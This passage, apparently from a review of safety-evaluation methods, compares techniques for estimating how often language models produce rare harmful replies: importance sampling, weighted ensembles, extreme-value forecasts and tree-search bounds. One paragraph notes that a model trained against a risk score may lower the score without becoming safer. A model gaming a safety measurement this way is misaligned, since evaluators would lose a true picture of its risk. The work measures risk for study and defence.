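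Eshra and colleagues warn that these figures are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. Real users don't write prompts this way, and the estimates depend heavily on how the prompts are generated. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimate was 0.93 percent with the common surrogate and 54.5 percent when the model served as its own surrogate. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

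Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times in each of four configurations and compared each configuration's average with direct sampling. All four averages were within the direct method's 95 percent interval, but Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. Ties can also cause error, because if many replies have exactly the cutoff length, the share that passes may not be the 10 percent that the formula assumes.

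More fundamentally, the method relies on mild misbehavior to guide it toward severe misbehavior. Suppose one unusual phrase makes a model write endlessly, while similar prompts get short replies. Those replies don't steer the method toward the phrase, so the estimate is too low for the same reason as in the cipher example.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) applies the idea of stages to unfinished replies to a single prompt. The method pauses generation at intervals, groups the partial replies by signs in the model's internal activity that harm is coming, and continues roughly equal numbers from each group. Suppose 2 of 100 partial replies look dangerous. The evaluator replaces them with 50 copies that share their original weight of 0.02, so each copy counts for 0.0004. The evaluator also reduces the other 98 to 50 replies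 that share a weight of 0.98. If 5 of the dangerous-looking copies end in harm and no other replies do, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002.

All the text comes from the original model, and the estimate is exactly unbiased for any number of replies and any way of grouping them. Poor grouping only makes it noisier. Liu and colleagues also note that an evaluator who changes the definition of harm can reuse the same replies. But their formula for the estimate's error holds only as the number of replies grows without limit. If harmful replies usually look innocent at the start, a small sample will often miss them.

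### Extending the shape of the tail

Extreme-value methods extrapolate from the worst cases in the sample to worse ones that it doesn't contain. Jones and colleagues start from each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a reply to that query shows the unwanted behavior. A query can have a p of 1 in 1,000 without ever producing a failure in the test. They convert p to a score

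ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls in a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent of the worst query's probability p by the same factor, which is 0.6 in this invented example.

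| The worst query in | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ | test |
| 10,000 | 10^(−1.8), or 1.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.08), or 8.3% | forecast |
| 1 million | 10^(−0.65), or 22% | forecast |

Mathematical theory partly supports the straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three standard forms, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that follows such a line. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel form by analogy with how a language model's error falls as its training grows.

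They tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. When they forecast from 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. Assuming a bell curve for the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

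The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, whereas a 95 percent upper limit may be too low at most 5 percent of the time. The forecasts are best guesses, so a cautious evaluator would have to add a margin. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. A smaller test that sampled whole replies had much smaller errors.

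The forecast did worse in a later test on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set.

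Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast error to three causes. Random noise in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of prompt missing from the test always makes it too low. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. At that rate, 87 percent of random samples of 44 prompts contain no such attack, compared with 6 percent of samples of 891. A line fitted to a sample without these attacks describes only the ordinary prompts.

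Researchers have proposed retraining the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60. But they caution that a model trained against a risk score may lower its score without becoming safer, so the evaluator should also check the model with measurements not used in training.

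Angell and colleagues used importance-sampling estimates from 30 percent of the paraphrased requests to predict the worst case in the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were good. This was easier than forecasting for unfamiliar kinds of request, because their random split put paraphrases of nearly every request in both parts.

### A certain limit on the wrong side

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives only a lower limit on the probability of harm, but the limit holds with certainty instead of 95 percent confidence. For a fixed prompt, the possible replies form a tree that branches at each token. The method searches for branches that a classifier labels harmful and adds up their exact probabilities. The true probability is at least this sum, because any harmful replies that the search misses would only add to it. The limit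 therefore holds even when the search is poor, though it is then less useful.

The upper limit in the same work is the ordinary Clopper–Pearson one, which has some probability of being wrong. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and each method could generate 1,000 tokens. At the standard sampling temperature of 1, with only the ten most likely tokens considered at each step, the lower limit was 4.25 in 10 million and the upper limit was 5.2 percent, more than 100,000 times higher.

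The lower limit can prove that a model fails a safety requirement, such as a regulator's rule allowing at most one harmful answer in 10 million for that prompt, but it can't show that harm is rare. In principle, the same search could also give a guaranteed upper limit, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the harmless complete replies it finds. But showing that harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000 would mean listing harmless replies that together cover more than 99.99 percent of the probability, which is infeasible for all but the shortest answers.

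Both limits apply to one prompt, one set of sampling settings and one definition of harm. In most of the experiments, that definition was a short list of forbidden words. The method also assumes that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. Nazeri and colleagues leave limits for a whole distribution of prompts to future work.

### What each method assumes

The last column of the table takes the grader's verdicts as correct.

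| Method | Target quantity | Added assumption | Finite-sample guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling with an exact limit | Failure rate under the sampling procedure | None beyond i.i.d. scores | Yes, but the upper limit is never below about 3/n |
| Importance sampling | Probability of harm for one prompt | The altered model covers every important kind of harm | Correct on average, but no useful upper limit |
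| Weighted Ensemble | Probability of harm for one prompt | Partial replies show signs of coming harm, and the sample is large | Correct on average, but no upper limit |
| RARETRAP | Share of artificial prompts that draw severe behavior | Milder behavior leads to severe behavior, and small changes can reach all of it | No |
| Extreme-value forecast | Highest elicitation probability among many future queries | The tail stays straight, and the test includes the most dangerous kinds of query | No |
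| Tree search | Probability of harm for one prompt | A harmful partial reply stays harmful | Yes, with certainty, but only a lower limit |
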